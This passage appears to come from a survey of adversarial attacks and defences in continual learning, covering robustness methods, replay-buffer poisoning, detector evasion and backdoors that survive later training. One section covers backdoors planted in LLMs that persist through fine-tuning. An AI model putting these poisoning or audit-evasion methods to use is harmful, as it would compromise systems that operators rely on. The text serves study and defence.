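Some stability carried over. Before either model had trained on StAdv, accuracy under that attack was 2.1% with ordinary adversarial training and 48.2% with ALR. Clean accuracy fell from 91.2% to 89.4%. The benefit was sensitive to the strength of the penalty. In a separate experiment with half the λ, accuracy under StAdv was only 17.4%.

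ALR also reduced forgetting. Fine-tuning on StAdv alone lowered accuracy under the original ℓ2 attack from 69.7% to 45.5% without ALR, and from 69.8% to 62.2% with it. The table shows the results after all four attacks. An image counts as correct under the worst attack only if the model classifies it correctly under every one.

| Fine-tuning rule | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the worst attack | Hours for the last update |
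|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 90.4% | 2.5% | 3.1 |
| Newest attack only, with ALR | 90.5% | 19.2% | 4.2 |
| One sampled attack per batch | 86.6% | 29.4% | 2.3 |
| One sampled attack per batch, with ALR | 87.6% | 34.9% | 3.4 |
| Most damaging attack on each image | 83.6% | 36.0% | 8.5 |

The paper's main reported gain, from 29.44% to 34.92% (5.48 percentage points), comes from adding ALR to the sampling rule. Training on the most damaging attack did slightly better without ALR, but its last update took two and a half times as long.

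The gain depended on the dataset and on which attack came first. The next table gives accuracy under the worst of the four attacks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The last column is for a model trained from scratch on the most damaging attack for each image.

| Dataset and first attack | Sampled attacks | Sampled attacks with ALR | Most damaging attack | Retrained from scratch |
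|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 29.4% | 34.9% | 36.0% | 37.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 37.2% | 38.2% | 41.5% | 37.4% |
| ImageNette, ℓ2 | 36.3% | 42.6% | 41.4% | 55.3% |
| ImageNette, ℓ∞ | 50.6% | 52.0% | 54.2% | 55.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | 10.6% | 8.1% | 14.6% | 18.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 15.8% | 16.0% | 18.6% | 19.2% |

The ALR penalty made little difference when training started with ℓ∞ attacks, and on CIFAR-100 it lowered accuracy when training started with ℓ2 attacks. The choice of first attack mattered more. With the sampling rule and no ALR, starting with ℓ∞ instead of ℓ2 added 5 to 14 points, although every model eventually trained on the same four attacks. A developer who already knows several attacks may therefore gain more from choosing the right one to train on first than from adding ALR.

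Retraining from scratch was clearly better on ImageNette when ℓ2 attacks came first, but it took 14.6 hours, while the last fine-tuning update with ALR took about half an hour. A defender could deploy the fine-tuned model first and replace it once the retrained one is ready.

### Learning without the old attacks

CRT assumes that the defender can rerun every old attack. Zhou and Hua (2024), in *Defense without Forgetting*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR, propose a method that keeps only the previous model. Anisotropic and Isotropic Replay (AIR) trains on the new attack while matching the previous model's outputs on two kinds of substitute data:

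- **Isotropic replay** adds random noise to the newly attacked images, then rotates, crops, flips or partly erases them. This disrupts the new attack's pattern but leaves the object recognisable.
- **Anisotropic replay** blends pairs of attacked images, with weights between 0.3 and 0.7, to fill the gaps between classes.

A further term keeps the new model's outputs similar on an attacked image and its noisy copy. The approach resembles learning without forgetting (LwF).

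When a CIFAR-10 network was trained on PGD and then on FGSM, its accuracy under PGD was 17.1% with ordinary adversarial training. With AIR it was 43.0%, about the same as after training on both attacks together. PGD and FGSM search the same set of small pixel changes, and FGSM is the weaker search, so a defender whose model already resists PGD has little reason to train on FGSM. The result shows that AIR limits forgetting, but it is little evidence of whether AIR can cope with a new kind of change. Zhou and Hua also did not test with AutoAttack, so the true robust accuracies may be lower.

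### Learning from a few examples

*Continual Adversarial Defense* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the defender has only ten labelled examples per class of each new attack. Its framework, CAD, leaves the original classifier unchanged and adds two networks. A defence model classifies attacked images, and a small weight estimator sets how much weight each classifier's output gets for a given input.

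CAD treats each class under each attack as a new class. With ten classes, outputs 0 to 9 of the defence model belong to the first attack and 10 to 19 to the second. Output 13 means class 3 under the second attack, which CAD reports as class 3. For each new attack, it fine-tunes only the new outputs, which limits overfitting to the few examples. It stores one average feature vector for each class under each attack instead of old images.

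On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, CAD's accuracy was between 81.9% and 83.7% on nine ℓ∞ attacks and 88.1% on clean images, compared with 89.8% on clean images for the undefended classifier. A harder CIFAR-10 sequence included attacks with four kinds of budget. CAD's average accuracy over the attacks seen so far fell from 94.5% to 78.2% by the end, while a version with unlimited examples and memory finished at 95.2%. The shortage of data therefore accounted for most of the decline.

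CAD's high scores depend on what its attacker doesn't know:

| | CRT | AIR | CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the defender has for a new attack | Its algorithm | A labelled training set and the attack's identity | Ten labelled examples per class |
| What the defender keeps | Training images and all earlier attacks | The previous model | Average features |
| What the attacker knows | The updated model | The updated model | The original classifier, but not the defence |

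Wang and colleagues criticise AIR for poor accuracy on both clean and attacked images, and question whether its setting is reasonable. AIR's clean accuracy is low, at 75.8% on CIFAR-10 after the sequence of clean images, FGSM and PGD. But its 43.1% accuracy under PGD is close to the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported for a single round of adversarial training. AIR is tested against an attacker who can compute gradients through the defended model, while CAD is tested against one who prepares every image against the unprotected classifier. The gap in their robust accuracy reflects this difference as well as the quality of the methods.

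### Does the defender notice the attack?

All three methods start after the defender has discovered an attack. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that discovery is straightforward when researchers publish the attack or a security team finds it. If an attacker finds it first, the defender needs a monitoring system that can detect the attack and reproduce it for training.

An altered image can look normal to a person and receive a confident label, so the system's records may not show an error. If one input in 10,000 is an attack and staff check 20 random inputs a day, they will come across an attack about once every 500 days. If an attack takes two months to discover, it hardly matters whether the update takes three hours or eight.

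Reproducing a new attack is difficult because the defender usually has the altered image but not the original. Even if the defender knew the exact change, it would fit many threat models. The same small change can fit both an ℓ∞ budget and an ℓ2 budget, for example, and training against the wrong one may leave the real attack effective.

CAD avoids this problem by learning from the examples themselves, but someone still has to find and label them. Wang and colleagues expect web crawlers, security staff and users to provide them. On ImageNet-100, ten examples per class means 1,000 attacked images for each new attack, and an attacker interested in only one class would never supply examples of the other 99.

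Until the update arrives, the model has only the robustness that carries over from earlier training. CAD's accuracy on four attacks it had not trained on averaged 71.9% at first and 77.0% after four updates, but these were ℓ∞ attacks similar to the known ones. Dai and colleagues tested a wider range of 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 models trained only against ℓ2 changes. Accuracy under the worst attack was 0.1% without ALR and 5.9% with it.

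### Attackers who respond to the update

An attacker can also rerun a known attack against the updated model. The CRT experiments allow for this by recomputing the test attacks after each update, but CAD's main experiments do not. An attacker who learned of the defence could look for changes that fool both the defence model and the weight estimator, and CAD's reported accuracy does not measure how often this would succeed.

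None of the experiments lets the attacker choose the next type of attack after seeing the update, but the CRT results suggest how much this could help the attacker. When the CIFAR-10 model with ALR was trained on StAdv through the sampling rule, it became more robust to StAdv, but its accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack, which it had not yet trained on, fell from 34.0% to 15.4%. Accuracy under the worst of all four attacks fell from 31.3% to 15.3%.

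The definition of CAR does not count this loss, because the ℓ∞ attack was not yet in the known set. A defender can check for such losses before releasing an update by comparing the old and new models on attack types held out of training.

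## Attacks on novelty detectors, stored memories and updates

An attacker can target parts of an open-world system that a fixed classifier lacks: its novelty detector, its update process and, often, its store of old examples. Poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from. A backdoor is a form of poisoning that makes the model produce a chosen output when an input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a photograph, but behave normally on other inputs.

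### Fooling the detector

To fool a detector, an attacker needs only control over their own inputs and either the model's gradients or many chances to query it. Suppose a detector uses the energy score and accepts any input that scores above 3 as a known class. An unknown animal with logits of 2, 1 and 0 scores 2.41, so the detector rejects it. If a small perturbation raises the largest logit to 3, the score becomes 3.17 and the detector accepts the animal. This can be easier than forcing one particular label, because the attacker can use any known class.

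An attacker can also make the detector reject a familiar input. A photograph of a known animal with logits of 4, 1 and 0 scores 4.07. Lowering the largest logit to 2.5 reduces the score to 2.77, and the detector rejects the photograph even though the classifier's top choice hasn't changed. A robustness certificate for the label therefore doesn't guarantee that the detector will accept the input.

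False alarms like these can overwhelm the people who label new classes. In the earlier example of 10,000 inputs, the detector raised 575 alarms, of which 80 were real. If an attacker added 500 altered photographs of known animals and the detector flagged them all, only 7% of the alarms would be real.

In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) retested detectors designed to resist such attacks. They ran PGD on both known and unknown images, with perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Almost all the detectors did worse than random guessing, which is possible because the attack can push the scores of unknown images above those of known ones. Earlier tests had used weaker attacks or smaller perturbations.

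Their own detector did much better. It uses features from an adversarially trained network and is trained on attacked versions of both known images and artificial unknown ones. But it relies on the artificial images resembling the unknown inputs it will meet, the same weakness that limits outlier exposure.

### Changing predictions on other people's inputs

Test-time adaptation lets one user's inputs affect another's results, because methods such as Tent rescale the network's internal signals using statistics from the whole batch.

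Suppose one signal normally has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker supplies five of the 100 inputs in a batch. If the signal is 10 for each of those five, the batch average rises to 0.5 and the standard deviation to about 2.4. An honest user's input with a signal of 1 is then rescaled to 0.21 instead of 1, which may be enough to change its label. A frozen model with fixed averages does not have this weakness.

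Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the attack in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*. They made models misclassify unaltered inputs from other sources by placing a small fraction of malicious inputs in the same batch. The attack worked against six adaptation methods. The attacker's inputs must share a batch with the victim's, which is more likely in a public service than in a hospital that processes only its own scans.

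One countermeasure is to blend the batch's statistics with those from training. Weighting the two equally would raise the honest user's value in the example from 0.21 to 0.41. However, the model would then correct for only half of a genuine shift in the average, such as one caused by dimmer lighting.

### Why a corrupted memory does lasting damage

A replay buffer can make a model learn the same corruption many times. In a typical experiment on Split CIFAR-10, each task has 10,000 images, and the network goes through them ten times in batches of 64. If every training step also replays 50 of the 500 images in the buffer, the network trains on each stored image about 156 times per task, but only ten times on each new one. A corrupted image can be replayed until another image overwrites it.

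Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, measured the effect on a system that labels network traffic as harmless or as one of seven types of attack. The system learned these eight classes in four stages, using the CICIDS2017 dataset and a replay buffer of stored examples. The researchers assumed an attacker who could alter the stored examples but had no access to the model.

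Replacing every label stored in the buffer with a wrong one reduced accuracy from 99.95% to 0.53%, about the same as training without a buffer. The buffer held only 1% of each class's training data, but the attack changed all of its labels again each time the system rebuilt it. The result therefore does not show what happens if an attacker flips 1% of the labels or gains access only once.

The poisoned model that Ariffin and colleagues tested probably learned the new classes correctly and the old ones with the wrong labels, as the poisoned buffer had trained it to do. They conclude instead that it labelled almost everything as a single class and could not learn even the newest data, which does not seem to fit their other figures. The two newest classes make up 0.52% of the test data, so a model that recognised only those would have about the accuracy they measured. They also report a macro-F1,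 which averages performance over classes with equal weight, of 0.21. A model that gave everything one label would have a macro-F1 near 0.001 at that accuracy.

A backdoor attack was harder to notice. Some stored examples carried an unusual timing pattern and the label "harmless", so that malicious traffic with the same pattern would pass. Overall accuracy was still 99.92% with a 1% buffer and fell to 97.76% with a 10% buffer. Ariffin and colleagues consider the 10% result stealthy, but the error rate had risen from 0.05% to 2.24%, or about 5,000 more mistakes on the test set, and an operator who tracked errors would have a good chance of noticing.

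The backdoor's success rate is uncertain. Three of the nine reported rates are above 100%, partly because triggers from earlier rounds remained in the test data. The other six range from 95% to 100%. The study used one dataset and one random seed, and it didn't test any defences. It recommends protecting the buffer against tampering and regularly checking its contents.

### Controlling which memories the model replays

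An insider may be able to cause forgetting without altering any stored data. In *Amnesia* (Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani, 2026), the attacker controls only the software that chooses which stored examples to replay. The attacker can read the labels and logged scores, such as each example's recent loss, but cannot change the images, labels or weights.

Two audits limit the attack. One checks that the number of replayed examples stays the same, and the other checks that their mix of classes stays close to the buffer's. The second audit can use the total variation (TV) distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in class shares. With ten equally common classes, a TV limit of 0.1 would let the attacker stop replaying one class and double the share of another. Under a limit based on KL divergence, the attacker's change is smoother and keeps every class in the mix.

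The table shows final accuracy for two replay methods with a buffer of 500 examples. The Tiny ImageNet test used 100 of the dataset's classes.

| Method and dataset | No attack | Attack within the KL limit | Attack within the TV limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ER, CIFAR-10 | 50.4% | 29.3% | 25.1% |
| DER++, CIFAR-10 | 64.0% | 33.1% | 30.7% |
| ER, CIFAR-100 | 35.2% | 20.3% | 21.8% |
| DER++, CIFAR-100 | 33.1% | 18.7% | 20.1% |
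| ER, Tiny ImageNet | 17.0% | 8.2% | 6.5% |

The audits compared class mixes in single batches and over windows of ten batches. The KL version usually stayed within the stricter reporting limits that Sharshar and colleagues set for stealth, while the TV version exceeded them more often.

The measurements do not fully support their explanation that the damage comes from replaying some classes less often. Each step replayed 50 examples, so swapping one example for one from another class changes the TV distance by 0.02. Yet for ER on CIFAR-10, 95% of batches reportedly stayed within about 0.005, so the class mix can hardly have changed in most batches. The attack also chose examples within each class, which could account for some of the damage. But when Sharshar and colleagues used the logged scores to choose examples without the rest of the attack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 65.2% to 68.6%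 with another replay method, so the cause of the large drop remains unclear.

If the choice of examples within each class matters, an audit of class shares would miss it. Sharshar and colleagues propose stronger protections, such as tamper-evident logs and a trusted source of randomness for choosing examples, but did not test them.

### Poisoning a single update

Systems without a buffer can still be attacked through the new data. In *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who supplies the data for one task but cannot see the model or the data for any other task. Their attacks apply ordinary image corruptions, such as blur, and leave the labels correct.

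The most damaging version for CIFAR-10 corrupted only one of the two classes in the third of five tasks. The network could then separate the two classes by the corruption instead of by the objects. The table compares final accuracy after this attack with final accuracy after corrupting both classes, for learning without forgetting (LwF), which stores no old images, and for a network trained on all the tasks together.

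| Training | Earlier tasks | Poisoned task | Later tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LwF, clean data | 62.3% | 50.2% | 63.9% | 60.5% |
| LwF, both classes corrupted | 59.1% | 39.9% | 65.4% | 57.8% |
| LwF, one class corrupted | 43.8% | 41.9% | 50.2% | 46.0% |
| All tasks together, clean data | 93.4% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 93.1% |
| All tasks together, one class corrupted | 93.8% | 46.2% | 92.7% | 83.8% |

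When the network trained on all tasks together, the damage stayed within the poisoned task. In continual learning, it spread to earlier and later tasks because training included no clean examples of other classes to correct the changes to shared weights. LwF may have been especially vulnerable because it relies on the new images to preserve old abilities, and those images were corrupted.

The attack was much weaker when it corrupted only 80% of the images in the affected classes, so an attacker needs control over nearly all the data for those classes. That would be difficult with one large training set, but Pawlak and colleagues point out that a single supplier might provide all the data for a small update. The validation examples would then come from the same supplier, so validation accuracy could look reasonable even if accuracy on clean images was poor.

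A buffer of clean old examples reduced the damage. The opposite happened in the intrusion-detection study, where the attacker targeted the buffer itself. Replay protects a model against a bad update only if the operator can also protect the buffer.

Other attacks are designed to cause forgetting but need more access. BrainWash (Abbasi and colleagues, 2024) slightly alters the current task's data so that training on it makes the model forget earlier tasks. According to Pawlak and colleagues, the attacker needs access to the trained model as well as the current data. Sharshar and colleagues call BrainWash particularly harmful to EWC. For experience replay on CIFAR-10, they list an accuracy of 25.5% under BrainWash and 29.3% under their own attack. The comparison favours BrainWash because it did not have to pass any audits.

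### Backdoors that survive later training

Continual learning sometimes removes a backdoor by accident. Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, planted three existing kinds of backdoor in a network during its first Split CIFAR-10 task, then trained it on the other tasks with LwF. All three backdoors stopped working after two or three new tasks.

Better protection against forgetting can also preserve a backdoor. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* how each main approach can do this. A penalty on weight changes can keep the backdoor's weights in place, replaying a contaminated buffer can reinforce the backdoor, and a frozen module can store it permanently.

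Deleting the training data does not solve the problem. *Backdoor Attack in Prompt-Based Continual Learning* (2024) considers a developer who receives data from several suppliers, one of them malicious. The targeted systems learn new tasks by adjusting prompts, which are small sets of added inputs, and may not store private user data for long. The published version, *Attack on Prompt*, warns that these systems' strong memory may also preserve poisoned knowledge.

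Guo and colleagues designed two backdoors to survive later updates:

- **The blind task backdoor** requires the attacker to tamper with the code that calculates the training loss. The developer then uses this code for every task, so the attacker needs no access to the data.
- **The latent task backdoor** requires control over the training of one task. The developer trains on all later tasks normally.

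The latent version of the attack ties the trigger to the neurons most important to a task, on the assumption that these change little afterwards. In one test, 200 neurons that mattered for the first task changed by an average of 0.05 over four later tasks, while 200 randomly chosen neurons changed by 0.36.

Guo and colleagues tested this backdoor with six continual learning methods, three datasets and two types of network. It usually succeeded on more than 90% of inputs containing the trigger, and its lowest average success rate was 82%. They also report that their attacks evaded two defences, SentiNet and I-BAU. But the latent backdoor often reduced accuracy on clean inputs. With EWC on one set of rearranged MNIST digits, accuracy fell from 90% to 80%, which a careful developer could notice.

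These tests used what Guo and colleagues call task-based continual learning. The clean accuracies suggest that the models were given the task each input came from. EWC, for example, scored 100% on Split MNIST. In van de Ven and colleagues' tests, it came close to that score only when the model was given the task.

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Class-Incremental Learning via Structural Invariant Anchoring* (ICML 2026) reports that the most advanced existing attack relies on the assumption that important neurons remain stable, and that this assumption fails in class-incremental learning. The latent backdoor relies on the same assumption. It may fail because all classes compete in a single output layer, so learning new classes disturbs what the network uses for old ones.

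The ICML paper proposes a replacement, PBTO. The attacker trains a substitute model on similar tasks and chooses a trigger that works on many successive versions of it, instead of relying on particular neurons. PBTO also ties the trigger to features in the early layers, where the paper finds that class-incremental models preserve knowledge in a stable form. The paper reports that PBTO kept a high success rate on every benchmark, while representative earlier attacks became much less effective.

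Guo and colleagues had found that in five of the six methods they examined, the weights of early layers changed more than those of later ones. The two findings may be compatible, because a layer's weights can change while some of the features it computes remain stable. The networks and settings also differed.

### Attacks that outlast updates to language models

Developers often download a language model and fine-tune it on their own data. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a backdoor planted before release survives such fine-tuning. Its method, P-Trojan, makes the training signal for the backdoor point in a similar direction to the signal for ordinary tasks, so later training is less likely to remove the backdoor. On models from the Qwen2.5 and LLaMA3 families, P-Trojan achieved over 99% persistence through several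 sequences of tasks and preserved accuracy on clean inputs.

The P-Trojan result shows that a developer cannot rely on harmless fine-tuning to weaken a backdoor, even though such fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. Cui and colleagues note that researchers had rarely examined how long backdoors last once users start fine-tuning a model.

Attackers can also design altered inputs (adversarial examples) that still work after a model is updated. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning* that existing adversarial examples often fail once a model learns new classes. Their method, SAE, looks for input changes that depend on more stable features of the target class. After a ninefold increase in the number of classes, it outperformed other attacks by an average of 31.28%. The attacker doesn't need to influence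 training, so checks on the training data would not stop the attack.

### What the defences cost

**Protecting stored data from tampering** has the least effect on learning. An operator can record a digital fingerprint of each example and its label when storing them, then check both for changes before replaying them. This would reveal labels that an attacker changed after storage, but not data that was already poisoned when it arrived or a biased choice of which examples to replay.

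**Purification** removes suspicious examples before training. Lin and colleagues divide the examples of each class into two clusters, using features from a fixed pretrained network. They treat the tighter cluster as suspicious, because images that share a trigger may have unusually similar features. They then try to correct the labels of the suspicious examples and put the examples that seem reliable back into the training set. They report better results than strong continual learning baselines.

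The method usually leaves a class intact if its two clusters are similar in size, because ordinary classes can also contain two groups. It therefore depends on poisoned examples being a minority of the class, but Pawlak and colleagues corrupted every image in a class. The method also skips the clustering check for classes with fewer than ten examples, so poisoning could go undetected in new classes that arrive with only a few labelled images.

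Purification can slow learning by removing genuine but unusual examples. If a wildlife camera takes most of its zebra photographs by day and a few in infrared at night, the night images may form a small, tight cluster. Removing them would delay the adaptation the update was meant to provide.

**Rollback** restores the previous model when an update looks harmful. Pawlak and colleagues save the weights before training on each task, then measure how much the network's internal signals have changed across its layers. If the change grows faster across the layers than it did for a known clean task, they restore the old weights and skip the new task.

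They tested the detector on a mixture in which 8% of tasks were poisoned. It caught 80% of the attacks that corrupted every class and 60% of those that corrupted half the classes. Its overall accuracy was 92.3% and 86.2%. These figures imply the following results for every 100 tasks:

| | Every class corrupted | Half the classes corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned tasks caught | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| Poisoned tasks missed | 1.6 | 3.2 |
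| Clean tasks skipped | 6.1 | 10.6 |

Since 92% of the tasks were clean, a detector that never raised an alarm would be 92% accurate. The overall accuracy is therefore unimpressive, but missing an attack may do more harm than skipping a clean task. Each task contained ten classes, so skipping six clean tasks would keep the model from learning 60 new classes unless someone reviewed the data and tried again.

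**Gated updates** take effect only after the new model passes a set of tests. The operator compares it with the current model on trusted examples that the data supplier did not provide, which guards against poisoned validation data. Testing each class separately can reveal forgetting that overall accuracy hides. But the tests will not detect a backdoor if none of the inputs contains its trigger.

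The tests also take time. In the earlier monitoring example, the hospital needed three months to label enough cases. An operator that has promised to respond to new attacks within a week can't wait that long, so it may have to run a smaller test and accept a greater risk of approving a bad update.

**Limiting how much an update can change the model** also limits what it can learn from clean data. In the extreme case, a frozen model learns nothing from either poisoned or clean data. Partial limits can reduce the damage to some tasks while increasing it for others. When Pawlak and colleagues made LwF's protection of old tasks ten times stronger, the damage to later tasks fell from 12.6 to 7.4 points, but the damage to earlier tasks rose from 3.1 to 7.1.

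### Laboratory results and documented incidents

Researchers tested the attacks above in the laboratory, on research datasets or openly available models, and gave themselves the access each attack required. Some of that access is common. Anyone can submit an altered input to a public service, and many developers train on data from outside suppliers. Developers also rely heavily on shared models. Guo and colleagues cite more than 600 million downloads from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, in August 2023. Altering a replay buffer or its selection software, however, would usually require an insider or a separate break-in.

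Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day because it had posted offensive messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by some users. The incident shows that people will try to manipulate a public system that responds to what they teach it. But it is weak evidence about poisoning, because the public account does not establish how many of the messages came from learning and how many were Tay repeating what users had told it to say.

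The lack of documented cases does not show that poisoning is rare in deployed systems. A successful backdoor may leave overall accuracy almost unchanged, and an operator who notices a model getting worse may blame a change in the environment instead of an attacker.
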